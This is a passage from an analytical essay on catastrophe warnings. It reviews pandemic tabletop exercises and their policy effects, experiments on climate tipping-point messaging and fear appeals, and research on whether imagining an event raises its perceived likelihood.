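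Peters's objection is stronger against the novel than against the policy, because a stock of medicines can be useful even if nobody could ever build the novel's virus. The comparison with tuberculosis is harder to answer. Last year's deaths are a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe that kills nobody in most years. But doctors can count the lives that tuberculosis treatment saves, and nobody could say how many the $300 million would save.

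Clinton seems to have seen the difficulty. He said he would be "the happiest man on Earth" if critics could say in 20 years that "Clinton was a kook; nothing happened". That wouldn't settle the argument, since nothing would happen if the precautions worked or if the threat was never real. He told the reporters that people shouldn't be too worried about an attack on an American city in the very near term, but that some group would very probably attempt or threaten one within a few years. Anthrax attacks took place in the United States in 2001.

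### How a pandemic exercise works

The organisers of a tabletop exercise write a scenario in advance. Participants act in their own jobs or more senior ones, and receive updates on the invented outbreak, often as mock television news. They have to make decisions in real time, such as whether to close schools or who gets the last doses of a drug, and then the organisers reveal what happens next. Straight afterwards, everyone meets for a debriefing, known as a hot wash, to discuss what went wrong. The organisers may also write a report with recommendations.

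In a 2018 World Health Organization (WHO) survey, 42 of 104 countries had held an exercise on pandemic flu in the previous five years, and 86 per cent of those had used a tabletop exercise. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* (Thornton, Iannotti and colleagues, 2021) cites the survey and reviews exercises in three countries. It covers four of the five exercises in this table. The fifth, Dark Winter, appears in *Tabletop Exercises*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

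| Exercise | Who took part | Invented emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, US, June 2001 | Prominent public figures, as the National Security Council | A covert smallpox attack, over two weeks |
| Cygnus, UK, October 2016 | 950 people, mostly at their usual workplaces | A "swan flu" that emerges in Thailand |
| Clade X, US, May 2018 | Ten security and epidemic experts, as government leaders | A new virus that kills 150 million people in a year, 15 million of them American |
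| Crimson Contagion, US, 2019 | 12 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and over 100 private partners | A respiratory virus that spreads from China and kills 586,000 Americans |
| Event 201, US, October 2019 | Leaders from business, government and public health | A coronavirus that kills 65 million people in 18 months |

In Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, governments tested their own plans. Cygnus followed a national tabletop exercise called Cygnet and went further by having people work from their usual desks. Research centres organised the other three exercises, which were public warnings as much as tests. According to PreventionWeb's *Clade X exercise*, that event aimed to identify problems that leaders could solve "with sufficient political will and attention". The organisers streamed it live on Facebook. Event 201 was meant to show how far businesses, governments and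 health agencies would have to cooperate.

### Did anyone act on them?

Dark Winter, a simulated smallpox epidemic, is the best evidence that exercises can influence policy. The players found that federal and state leaders fought over who was in charge, and that vaccine stocks ran out as the epidemic grew. Not long afterwards the government committed to a national supply of smallpox vaccine, and in 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. History News Network's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Trump*, an extract from a *Nature* article, quotes the view of Tom Inglesby, who helped lead Dark Winter and a similar exercise in 2005. He thinks the two exercises encouraged Congress to act, along with the fresh memory of the 2001 terrorist and anthrax attacks.

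Inglesby is well placed to know, but he is judging an exercise he helped organise. The attacks of 2001 came within months of Dark Winter and would probably have led to more spending on vaccines even without the exercise. The stockpile was already three years old. Even if the exercise changed no one's mind, it may have helped by giving officials a list of things to buy when money became available.

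The British record is less encouraging. Cygnus produced 22 lessons, and an official paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matches them to the government's later planning work. The paper shows that officials were working on these subjects, but not that they finished. The government kept the Cygnus report secret until the *Guardian* obtained a copy in May 2020. In June, the government told the House of Lords that publication was "not in the national interest", and it did not publish a report until October. In the United States, the public first saw the draft report on Crimson Contagion when the *New York Times* published it in March 2020.

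Several pandemic exercises revealed problems with the supply of protective equipment. Participants in a Dallas exercise in 2006 ran short of it. The British exercise Winter Willow showed in 2007 that more work was needed on the surge in demand for masks. Supply was also a concern in Silver Swan, held in Scotland in 2015, and Cygnus showed a need for clarity about who would get equipment from the national stockpile. Clade X found that demand for masks would far exceed supply, and Crimson Contagion found that manufacturers couldn't meet it. TIME reports that the American stockpile ordered 500 million respirator masks when COVID-19 was already spreading. Exercises in the United States and Britain had predicted the shortage for over a decade, but neither country had solved the problem.

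Participants usually judge pandemic exercises a success. Between 70 and 90 per cent of those who gave feedback on Cygnus agreed that it had achieved its aim, and 90 per cent of those who answered a survey on Silver Swan thought it had mostly or completely met its objectives. But they were rating the event itself, which can go well even if nobody acts on its findings. None of the organisers seems to have measured whether participants came to think a pandemic more likely, or whether their departments then spent more than departments that had not taken part.

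Before COVID-19, an international index of health security ranked the United States first in the world, the United Kingdom second and New Zealand 35th. The first two had run some of the biggest exercises. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) calls the United States the worst affected developed country and reports that New Zealand was among those that fared better. Running exercises and ranking high on such an index therefore doesn't guarantee that a country will fare well. But three countries are far too few to show that exercises don't work, and New Zealand is a remote island country.

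### What the exercises missed

Cygnus and the 2011 British plan behind it were both about flu. Cygnus recommended a better strategy for antiviral drugs, among other things, but doctors had no proven antiviral for the new coronavirus when it arrived. None of the Cygnus findings that Thornton and colleagues list is about mass testing, contact tracing or stay-at-home orders. Crimson Contagion came closer to the COVID-19 pandemic, with a respiratory virus that spread from China and confusion over which federal agency was in charge. Its scenario had 586,000 deaths, while COVID-19 has killed over a million Americans.

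Clade X and Event 201 were too pessimistic about vaccines. Their scenarios had no vaccine, whereas people were getting COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the first reported cases. Event 201's organisers thought countries should keep travel and trade going, but many governments closed their borders during COVID-19. Dark Winter covered two weeks after a deliberate attack, and resembled COVID-19 mainly in the disputes between federal and state leaders.

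The organisers also failed to imagine a president who sidelined his own public health agency, the omission that gives the *Nature* article its title. They had imagined leaders who were overwhelmed or who quarrelled. An exercise like Clade X, in which experts play the leaders, is likely to miss the possibility of such a president because experts tend to listen to other experts.

### Event 201 and the conspiracy theories

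Event 201, a pandemic exercise, took place on 18 October 2019, about ten weeks before Chinese doctors identified a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. By late January 2020, people on social media were claiming that its organisers had predicted the pandemic or planned it. Many named Bill Gates, because his foundation had been a co-host. The Johns Hopkins centre replied that the exercise was not a prediction, and that the 65 million deaths in its fictional scenario were not a forecast for the new virus. The claims kept spreading, and in August 2020 the film *Plandemic: Indoctornation* presented the exercise as evidence of a plot.

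Coronaviruses were an obvious choice for a scenario, since they had already caused outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS a decade later. The organisers had recommended that governments and companies do more about misinformation. They had also streamed the event online, which gave conspiracy theorists plenty of footage to cut into clips.

Holding such exercises in private can also breed suspicion, as it did when the British government kept Cygnus secret. An NHS doctor and a journalist went to court because they believed that officials were still hiding findings. Secrecy also meant that nobody outside government could press ministers to act on the 22 lessons. Organisers can't prevent a scenario from resembling a later event, since it must be realistic to be useful for training. They can publish its sources and label it as fiction beforehand, as NASA did with its invented asteroid, although being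 open about their scenario did not protect Event 201's organisers from suspicion.

### After millions of real victims

People who warn of pandemics have always been at a disadvantage because they have no victims to point to, and COVID-19 ought to have changed that. Cullinan reports 7 million official deaths and 28 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years), and most adults alive today remember the pandemic. If the lack of victims were the main obstacle to preparing for pandemics, governments should have done far more after 2020 than before.

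On 20 May 2025, WHO's member countries adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. But they postponed an annex on sharing pathogens and their genetic data quickly, and on who then gets the resulting vaccines and drugs. Countries cannot sign the treaty until they adopt the annex, so it does not yet bind any of them. Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026. In November they aimed to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

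Cullinan writes that other global crises have made leaders less interested in preparing for pandemics, barely three years after WHO declared the emergency over. The draft declaration for a UN meeting on pandemics in September 2026 contained few practical plans. In the United States, parts of the 2006 preparedness act, which Inglesby credits partly to Dark Winter, expired in September 2023 because Congress did not renew them in time. Interest in hurricane protection in New Orleans faded in a similar way after Katrina, though on a much smaller scale.

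Some advocates have responded by presenting pandemic preparedness as a matter of defence instead of health. At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat it as "biodefence", a part of national security and not an optional health expense, as Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*. Clinton made a similar case in 1999. Defence ministries spend heavily to prepare for wars that may never happen, and they aren't expected to identify victims first. But companies that sell vaccines gain from such spending, which gives voters a reason to be suspicious.

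The PRIME Commission, a research project on COVID-19 in 20 countries coordinated by the National University of Singapore and the *Lancet*, found that the people whom governments failed to protect had much in common. They lived in crowded housing, could not afford to stop working, lacked identity papers or did not speak the main language. In Indonesia, people without a national identity number could not get vaccinated. Someone warning of the next pandemic cannot name its victims, but can say which groups are likely to be among them and feature people who already live in those conditions.

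The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry recommended regular nationwide exercises with published findings. This led to Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation in British history, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records. The main sessions, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered in turn the emergence, containment and mitigation of an invented pandemic. A session on recovery was due in 2026. A minister told the House of Lords in January that each phase had involved 6,000 professionals. The organisers also consulted about 2,000 members of the public through focus groups and surveys (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

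In the same debate Baroness Finn, a Conservative, pointed out that a real pandemic is relentless, while Pegasus was held on separate days with weeks of rest between them. Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat, said that local emergency planners now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. The minister cited £460 million of long-term health investment and put off the question of more money for local planners until after a trial scheme.

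Pegasus has already influenced policy more visibly than Cygnus did. The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published in March, draws on early findings from Pegasus, replaces the 2011 flu plan and includes improvements for England by 2030. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts the investment in the strategy at about £1 billion. The full report on Pegasus is due this winter. An inquiry with formal recommendations may explain the difference better than the exercise itself, since ministers have to report on whether they have carried out the recommendations, even after the public has lost interest.

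In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* concluded that the government "appears complacent" about national emergencies in general, and that the UK is underprepared. The committee wants ministers to be less "squeamish" about describing threats, because it thinks the public would respond to honesty with trust rather than alarm. The calm coverage of the asteroid 2024 YR4 gives that view some support. In 1976, President Ford was open about not knowing how serious the swine flu threat was, but he also asked every American to get vaccinated, and people remembered the vaccine rather than his openness.

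## Does warning of climate tipping points raise concern?

Few researchers have tested whether the term "tipping point" raises concern about climate change, and the effects they have found are small. Many climate scientists have used the term since about 2005 to make warming sound urgent. Warnings about warming can sound dull because it builds up by fractions of a degree over decades. Health officials can remind people of earlier pandemics, but nobody remembers an ice sheet collapsing, which warming could cause.

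### From a trend to a threshold

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised the term "tipping point" in 2000 with his book *The Tipping Point*. In 2005 the climate scientist James Hansen warned in a lecture of climate tipping points "beyond which there is no redemption", according to the news site Grist. In 2008 Tim Lenton and colleagues published a much-cited paper on which parts of the climate might tip. They feared that smooth projections of warming were giving society a false sense of security. Unlike a smooth curve, a threshold gives campaigners a specific event to warn about and a distance to it.

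Tipping depends on feedback. In the Arctic, warming melts sea ice, and the darker water absorbs more sunlight, which causes more warming. If each degree of warming causes a further g degrees, an initial degree leads to a total of 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − g) when g is below 1. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) put the extra warming from lost sea ice at 0.3 to 0.5 °C for each degree in the Arctic. Warming therefore stops at a total of 1.4 to 2 °C for each initial degree. If g rises to 1, the change continues even if its original cause ends, until the system settles into a new state.

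Bellamy (2023), in *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, searched British national newspapers and English-language news sites around the world and found no mention of climate tipping points before 2002. Coverage then grew, levelled off after 2007 and rose rapidly again from around the time of the Paris climate conference in 2015. The first Norwegian newspaper article on the subject appeared in April 2006 under the headline "Is it too late to turn back?". Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, counted fewer than 50 articles a year across more than 100 Norwegian newspapers until 2017 and a growing number since.

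Campaigners often add a vivid scene to their warnings. For example, an essay on tipping points in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Catastrophic Climate Change* opens at a glacier in Greenland that moves about 40 metres a day, as a crack begins to form high in the ice.

### What moved in the tests

Bellamy surveyed 1,773 people, chosen to match the British population in age, region, voting record and other respects, and asked which of ten possible tipping points they had heard of. The best known were the loss of Arctic sea ice (58 per cent) and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest (54 per cent). Only 20 per cent had heard that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, might slow down. A quarter had heard of none.

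Bellamy then told people what each change would do, and asked which were likely and which seriously threatened humanity. The Amazon came top on both questions. People ranked the Atlantic slowdown last as a threat and close to last for likelihood, even though they had just read that it could cool parts of the northern hemisphere by 2 to 10 °C and *The Day After Tomorrow* had dramatised it in 2004. The availability heuristic may be part of the reason, since people had heard much more about the rainforest. But only 20 per cent had heard of a "Hothouse Earth", in which several tipping points set each other off, and people still ranked it among the gravest threats.

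Everyone in this survey read about tipping points, so it can't show whether the warning raises concern. In a preregistered German experiment from the summer of 2020, discussed by Bellamy and by Nadeau and colleagues, researchers randomly assigned 381 people to four groups. One group read that temperatures would rise steadily if emissions did not fall, and watched a straight line climb across a graph. Another read that the climate would change abruptly once it passed tipping points, and watched a curve that grew steeper. A third group read only general facts about climate change, and the fourth read nothing.

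People who saw the tipping-point message rated abrupt change as more likely than those who had seen the straight line, with averages of 5.6 and 4.8 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.54). The message had no detectable effect on their overall perception of the risk, their negative feelings about climate change, or their belief that they or society could do something about it. The researchers calculated that the data on risk perception were about 80 times more probable if the messages made no difference than if they did.

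People could also promise an environmental group part of a €50 voucher they had a chance of winning. Those who saw either forecast promised about €7 more than those who read nothing, but the tipping-point forecast did no better than the steady one. The evidence for the €7 gap is weak because the overall test only just reached significance (p = 0.045) and the researchers treated donations as an exploratory question. If the gap is real, a specific forecast may encourage giving whether or not it includes a tipping point.

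The sample limits what we can conclude from the lack of effect on concern. Most participants were women with a university education who were already alarmed about climate change. Their negative feelings averaged 6.3 out of 7, which left little room for any message to raise them. Each group also had only about 95 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of around d = 0.4 but not one much smaller.

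Nadeau and colleagues used a larger sample and looked for a smaller effect. In late 2022 they surveyed 851 Norwegian adults, first asking what they knew about climate tipping points. Just over half had little or no familiarity with them, and only 13 per cent could give a correct example or describe a correct feature. Even that figure overstates their knowledge, because many of the examples were about melting ice in general or Arctic sea ice, which most climate scientists no longer think has a tipping point.

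Participants rated their concern about climate change, spent two or three minutes reading about either tipping points or climate change in general, and then answered the same questions again. Concern rose slightly among those who read about tipping points and did not change among the others. The two groups ended up 0.14 standard deviations apart, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.27. After allowing for people's earlier answers, the difference was 0.08. Most of the change came from people who had agreed that they were concerned and now agreed completely. The researchers did not ask anyone to give money or take any other action.

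The German and Norwegian results are compatible, because the German experiment rules out a large effect on concern, and the Norwegian one suggests a very small effect that an experiment the size of the German one would miss. Neither result helps much with persuading unconcerned people. That group may be smaller than campaigners assume, since about 72 per cent of Americans and 85 per cent of people worldwide believe climate change is happening, according to *Behavioral Interventions Motivate Action to Address Climate Change* (Sinclair et al., 2025).

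Nadeau and colleagues suspect that a short text is not enough to teach people an unfamiliar idea, and suggest trying games or stories. In an earlier study, scientists and campaigners at a climate conference played a negotiation game about tipping points. Interviews and comments suggested that their concern grew, but their ratings did not change significantly, perhaps because they were already very worried. Longer formats might work better, but there is no good evidence of this yet.

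### The dispute over the term

A group of climate and social scientists led by Robert Kopp of Rutgers University thinks scientists should mostly stop using the term "tipping point". In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that the term now covers too much. Researchers have applied it to ocean currents, the Amazon, migration, electric cars and food waste. Even the climate examples differ. An ice sheet may melt irreversibly but take centuries to do so, whereas Gladwell's readers would expect a sudden change.

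A tipping point may also have no single threshold temperature. One review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation anywhere between 1.4 and 8 °C of warming. In at least some climate models, the circulation sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical emissions, so no particular temperature marks the boundary. The wide range may therefore reflect more than uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

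Kopp and colleagues think this matters for public warnings, because journalists and even climate negotiators have confused tipping points with the target of keeping warming to 1.5 °C, which governments chose for both scientific and political reasons. If people expect disaster at 1.5 °C and nothing obvious happens, they may stop believing scientists. Asteroid experts run a similar risk if they issue many alerts that come to nothing. The risk is worse for climate scientists, because the harm may already be under way when the public decides the alarm was false.

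Their remaining objection is political. Governments tend to act after an event everybody recognises as a crisis, such as Hurricane Sandy, which led New York to spend heavily on protection. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing today. He would rather tie the risk of a melting ice sheet to coastal floods that people have seen, and call the less predictable changes "potential surprises".

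This is good advice for coastal planning, and it fits what happened in California after Katrina. But it is a weak way to prevent irreversible change. A flood in 2040 might persuade a city to build a sea wall, but by then it might be too late to save the ice sheet that threatens the city. Advocates of the term "tipping point" want people to act before a disaster happens, and Kopp's group offers little evidence that "potential surprises" would better persuade them to. None of the experiments compared the two terms.

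Lenton replied through Grist that the paper misrepresented his group's efforts to define tipping points and could leave readers thinking that they do not exist. In his experience, the term helps people understand climate risk. He has worked on the subject for two decades, but his experience doesn't settle how the public responds to the term. He also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Abrams and colleagues, which answers the charge of vagueness more fully. They reserve the term for changes that have feedback strong enough to sustain itself, a threshold, and persistence, meaning that the change is hard to reverse. They concede that the threshold usually depends on several conditions. The Amazon's, for instance, depends on temperature, rainfall, the severity of the dry season and how much forest people have cleared.

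The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, published by the University of Exeter that October, kept the wide scope that Kopp's group had criticised, covering society and technology as well as the climate. Its best-known conclusion was that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point. Manjana Milkoreit led its chapter on *Acting on Earth system tipping points*, even though the Norwegian experiment she had helped run found only a very small effect on concern.

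Physicists have also criticised the report's definition. In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) point out that it describes a tipping point as something that "occurs", which blurs the threshold with the change that follows. The difference matters for warnings because a system may tip long after it crosses a threshold, or not at all if the temperature drops soon enough. A review that builds on the report concludes that the world must eventually cool to about 1 °C above pre-industrial levels, according to The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points*. "We must bring the temperature back down quickly" is a more accurate message than "too late", and it gives people something to do.

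The public may misunderstand the terms scientists use for tipping points. For *An Up-HILL Battle*, Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026) held four focus groups with 29 staff of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. Asked what "tipping point" meant, participants most often wrote "point of no return" or "irreversible", which is close to what scientists mean. They had much more trouble with the words scientists use about the Atlantic circulation. When eight small teams tried to match everyday definitions with scientific ones, only one team succeeded for "collapse" and none did for "shutdown". The Met Office uses "collapse" to mean that the circulation is very weak, but participants thought of something falling down suddenly. Some compared "shutdown" to turning off a computer, which is quick and easy to undo.

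These were volunteers who work for a weather service, so the general public would probably find the terms even harder. Macneill and colleagues called such risks "high-impact climate possibilities" and dropped the usual label "low-likelihood", because people interpret it in different ways and scientists often can't put a number on the probability. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people that give some reason to be cautious about the label. When scientists called a climate outcome "unlikely", people thought the scientists agreed with each other less than when they gave it "a small probability", although the two phrases can describe the same odds. A scientist who calls the collapse of an ocean current unlikely may therefore give the impression that scientists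 disagree about it.

### Does alarm make people give up?

Many people who work on climate communication believe frightening messages backfire. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) disputes the theory that without hope people sink into despair and apathy. Kopp and colleagues hypothesize that tipping points encourage "doomism", but leave this for others to test.

Some evidence points that way. Bellamy reports that he and a colleague surveyed 287 people at the University of East Anglia for a study published in 2011, and found a strong story of helplessness and collapse in what they said about tipping points. But that study did not compare them with people who had been thinking about ordinary climate change, so the gloom may have been there already. In his 2023 survey Bellamy asked the same people how well humanity would respond to each:

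| Humanity's response will be | Climate change in general | Tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| Ineffective | 46.1% | 49.2% |
| Don't know | 10.7% | 15.7% |

People were less hopeful about tipping points, and the difference was highly significant. But the proportion who expected an ineffective response rose by only three points, while "don't know" rose by five, which looks more like uncertainty about an unfamiliar subject than despair. Between 56 and 83 per cent of the same people also backed each of the six responses that Bellamy described, from reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to using energy more efficiently.

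The German experiment is a better test of fatalism because it randomly assigned people to read about tipping points. Those who did felt no less able to make a difference, alone or together, than those who didn't. One measure was poor: it asked how much control we would have over climate change if emissions did not fall, and almost everyone answered "very little". But the questions about what people could achieve were reasonable, and a single short message seems not to have discouraged anyone much, though the experiment can't show what years of such headlines do.

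Psychologists have studied the general question for decades by testing fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger in order to change people's behaviour. The usual theory is that frightened people deal with the danger if they think they can do something that works, and otherwise deal with their fear by avoiding the subject or denying the danger. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles with 27,372 participants and found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average d of 0.29. The appeals worked better when they told people what they could do and when they asked for something people had to do only once. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

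Most of that research is about personal health, and it applies only partly to climate change. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk whatever anybody else does, but someone who gives up flying makes no measurable difference to the Greenland ice sheet, so telling people what they can do themselves is a less convincing answer to the fear. An honest message would have to describe what governments or large groups can do, and persuade people that they will do it. It is some reassurance that health campaigns have not backfired, but the average effect of 0.29 is probably too optimistic for a warning about an ocean current.

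The largest test on climate itself found that an alarming message increased sharing but not action. Pomona College Magazine's *Testing Climate Change Messaging Through Behavioral Science* (2024) describes how a team of 250 researchers tried a set of messages, including one of "doom and gloom", on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The gloomy message was the best at getting people to share climate information, raising the proportion willing to do so by about 12 percentage points. But it reduced the effort people put into a tedious on-screen task that earned real trees, and none of the other messages increased that effort. The researchers' own account, Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action*, acknowledges that the gloomy approach does not always spur action. Judging the message by shares alone would therefore overstate its success.

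Troy et al. (2025), in *Can you picture it*, showed American adults good climate futures, bad ones, or both, and looked at how fear, hope and the urge to argue back affected their intentions to act. They found that the positive messages had risks as well as benefits, so hope is not obviously a safer choice.

Alarm could also lead people to support extreme measures rather than become apathetic. Kopp and colleagues worry that belief in a precise threshold will lead to calls for drastic steps to stay below it, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun. In 2023 Cole and Constantino, in *The Effects of Communication about Climate Tipping Points on Collective Climate Action*, registered a plan to show people a mock news article about tipping points and measure their emotions, their sense that action can work, what they would pay for climate policy and their behavior. They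 also planned to ask how far people would give up civil liberties, a question that none of the earlier tests had included.

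## Does imagining a catastrophe make it seem more likely, and is that a fair way to warn?

Psychological studies since the 1970s have often found that imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Readers of a warning about a collapsing ice sheet have to imagine something nobody alive has seen, but most of the evidence comes from small studies of ordinary events, and a preregistered experiment on climate dangers found no effect.

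An invented story about a catastrophe is not new evidence that the catastrophe will happen, so a warning told as a story may mislead readers if it makes them think the catastrophe more likely. But it may also correct readers who thought the danger unlikely only because they couldn't picture it.

### Carter, cable television and an unfamiliar disease

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a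 major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

Asking some students to also explain how the imagined event might come about made no further difference. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, since the students could now picture the event more easily. They had learned nothing new about either candidate. Carter won, so the exercise moved one group towards the right answer and the other away from it.

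*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper) describes similar results that Gregory and colleagues published in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. The cable result is valuable because few studies of imagination measure action. But it may not apply to warnings, because imagining cable television could make people want it more without changing how likely they think anything is.

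Sherman and colleagues had students imagine catching a disease. Doing so made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. People seem to take the difficulty of picturing something as a sign that it is unlikely. A campaigner who asks the public to "imagine the Atlantic circulation collapsing" without helping them picture it could therefore make the collapse seem less likely.

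### Imagining the same thing four times

Someone who reads a long novel about a pandemic spends hours thinking about one, and may return to the idea for weeks. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested the effect of repeatedly imagining an event, using 30 students in Boston. Each student listed people, places and objects from their own life, and the researchers combined these at random. The student then had 12.5 seconds to imagine each event, which had to take place in the next five years and involve a given combination, such as a certain friend, a baseball stadium and a phone. Some events had to be pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral.

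The next day the students imagined half of the events three more times. After a ten-minute break they imagined all of them once more and rated how plausible each was, from 1 to 5. Unpleasant events averaged 2.27 when imagined once that day and 2.77 when imagined four times. The ratings rose from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant events and from 2.66 to 2.79 for neutral ones, though the rise for neutral events could easily be chance.

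Plausibility tended to rise more among students whose emotional arousal also rose more (r = 0.59). This correlation among 30 people can't show that emotion caused the change. The researchers' follow-up, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, again found that repeatedly imagined events seemed more plausible (2.93 against 2.60).

Plausibility differs from probability. Szpunar and Schacter asked people about plausibility because they feared that likelihood ratings for such odd, specific events would be close to zero, hiding any change. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* uses "plausibility" to mean how readily people can imagine a future and treat it as something to act on. A reader might find nuclear war more plausible in this sense after reading a novel about it, but still consider it just as likely as before.

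Imagining an event repeatedly can also make it seem less plausible. In *Coming to Grips With the Past*, De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had students imagine how events in their own past might have gone better, worse or just differently. After four repetitions, the alternatives were more detailed and easier to picture than after one, but seemed less plausible. The researchers suggest that people compare an imagined past with what really happened and notice more differences each time. People have no real outcome to compare an imagined future with. Warnings sometimes ask people to picture a near miss as if it had ended in disaster. If the result also holds for public events, it is a reason to describe a future asteroid impact instead of one that could have happened but didn't.

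### Floods, fires and viruses

The experiment closest to a real warning had a disappointing result. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) randomly assigned 170 students in Bergen to think about climate change in one of two ways. Half imagined specific episodes in their own future, such as encountering a flooded road while driving or swimming in a lake full of dangerous bacteria. The others thought in general terms about how floods and extreme temperatures might become more frequent.

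Students who imagined the episodes rated the personal risk from floods at 4.75 on a seven-point scale, and the others rated it at 4.89. The ratings were 6.16 and 6.07 for extreme temperatures, and 6.46 and 6.56 for climate change as a whole. None of these differences was reliable. In an earlier study by the same researchers, imagining a terrorist attack did not raise its perceived risk either.

There are three reasons not to treat this result as a refutation of Carroll. The exercise made the students' thoughts only slightly more vivid (5.51 against 5.17 on a seven-point scale). Ratings of climate change were already near the top of the scale. And the researchers asked how risky it would be *if* the students experienced more floods, which is mainly a question about how bad floods are, whereas Carroll's students judged how likely an event was. Bø and Wolff also discuss an earlier experiment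 that measured perceived probability, in which people who pictured environmental disasters thought them more likely and later behaved in a greener way.

In their pilot study, Bø and Wolff surveyed tourists about several climate dangers. Those who found a danger's consequences easier to imagine also tended to think the danger more likely (r = 0.44). This correlation fits the availability heuristic, but it fits the reverse explanation equally well, because people probably spend more time imagining what they already expect.

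A vivid message doesn't always lead people to imagine more. In a preregistered experiment for *Visualizing in the Mind's Eye* (2026), 400 Americans learned that a wildfire had a 1, 5 or 9 per cent chance of damaging their home within 30 years. Some saw the odds as rows of plain grey squares and others as rows of little burning houses. People who saw the grey squares had more mental images, and 49 per cent of them pictured harm to themselves or people they knew, against 30 per cent of those who saw orange burning houses. The researchers suspect that a drawing of a burning house leaves people little to imagine for themselves.

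The type of picture had no significant overall effect on fear or on how much people would pay. Grey squares were associated with more images, more images with more fear, and more fear with higher payments, but the combined effect was tiny. The researchers note that earlier studies of vivid messages have had mixed results. Making a warning more vivid is therefore an unreliable way to change what people think or do.

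### What people imagine with

People can't remember an event that has never happened, so they have to imagine it using other memories. *Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this process. In the model, a person who thinks about a new danger recalls experiences that resemble it and uses them to picture it. An experience can raise the person's estimate of how likely the danger is by helping them picture it, or lower the estimate by crowding out other memories that would have made the danger easier to picture.

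They developed the model to explain answers from 4,525 Americans they surveyed in 2020 about COVID-19. The median person thought that 3.3 per cent of infected people would die, while scientists put the figure at about 0.68 per cent. People who had been in hospital in the past year for something other than COVID-19 gave an average estimate of 11.8 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for everyone else. People who overestimated how many Americans have red hair also tended to give high estimates for COVID-19, perhaps because some people find it easier to imagine rare things.

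Surveys can't establish that the memories caused the estimates, so the researchers also ran a preregistered experiment about a severe cyberattack. They prompted randomly chosen participants to recall certain experiences before judging how likely an attack was. Recalling an experience raised the estimate more if the experience resembled a cyberattack, even if it had nothing to do with computers.

The model helps explain why a pandemic may be easier to imagine than the collapse of an ice sheet, since almost everyone has been ill. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) add that people believe more strongly in an imagined event if it fits what they know of their own lives. A writer might therefore do better to set a pandemic in an ordinary school or hospital than in a secret laboratory, but neither group tested warnings.

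The availability heuristic has held up in a large replication. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in the replication atlas, reports that nearly 3,000 people judged certain letters more common at the start of words than in third place, as in the original study (d = 0.5). But that experiment tested judgments of word frequency, so it doesn't show that imagining a disaster makes it seem more likely.

### An invasion of Poland

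The conjunction fallacy is a separate problem that concerns the details of a story. In July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations.

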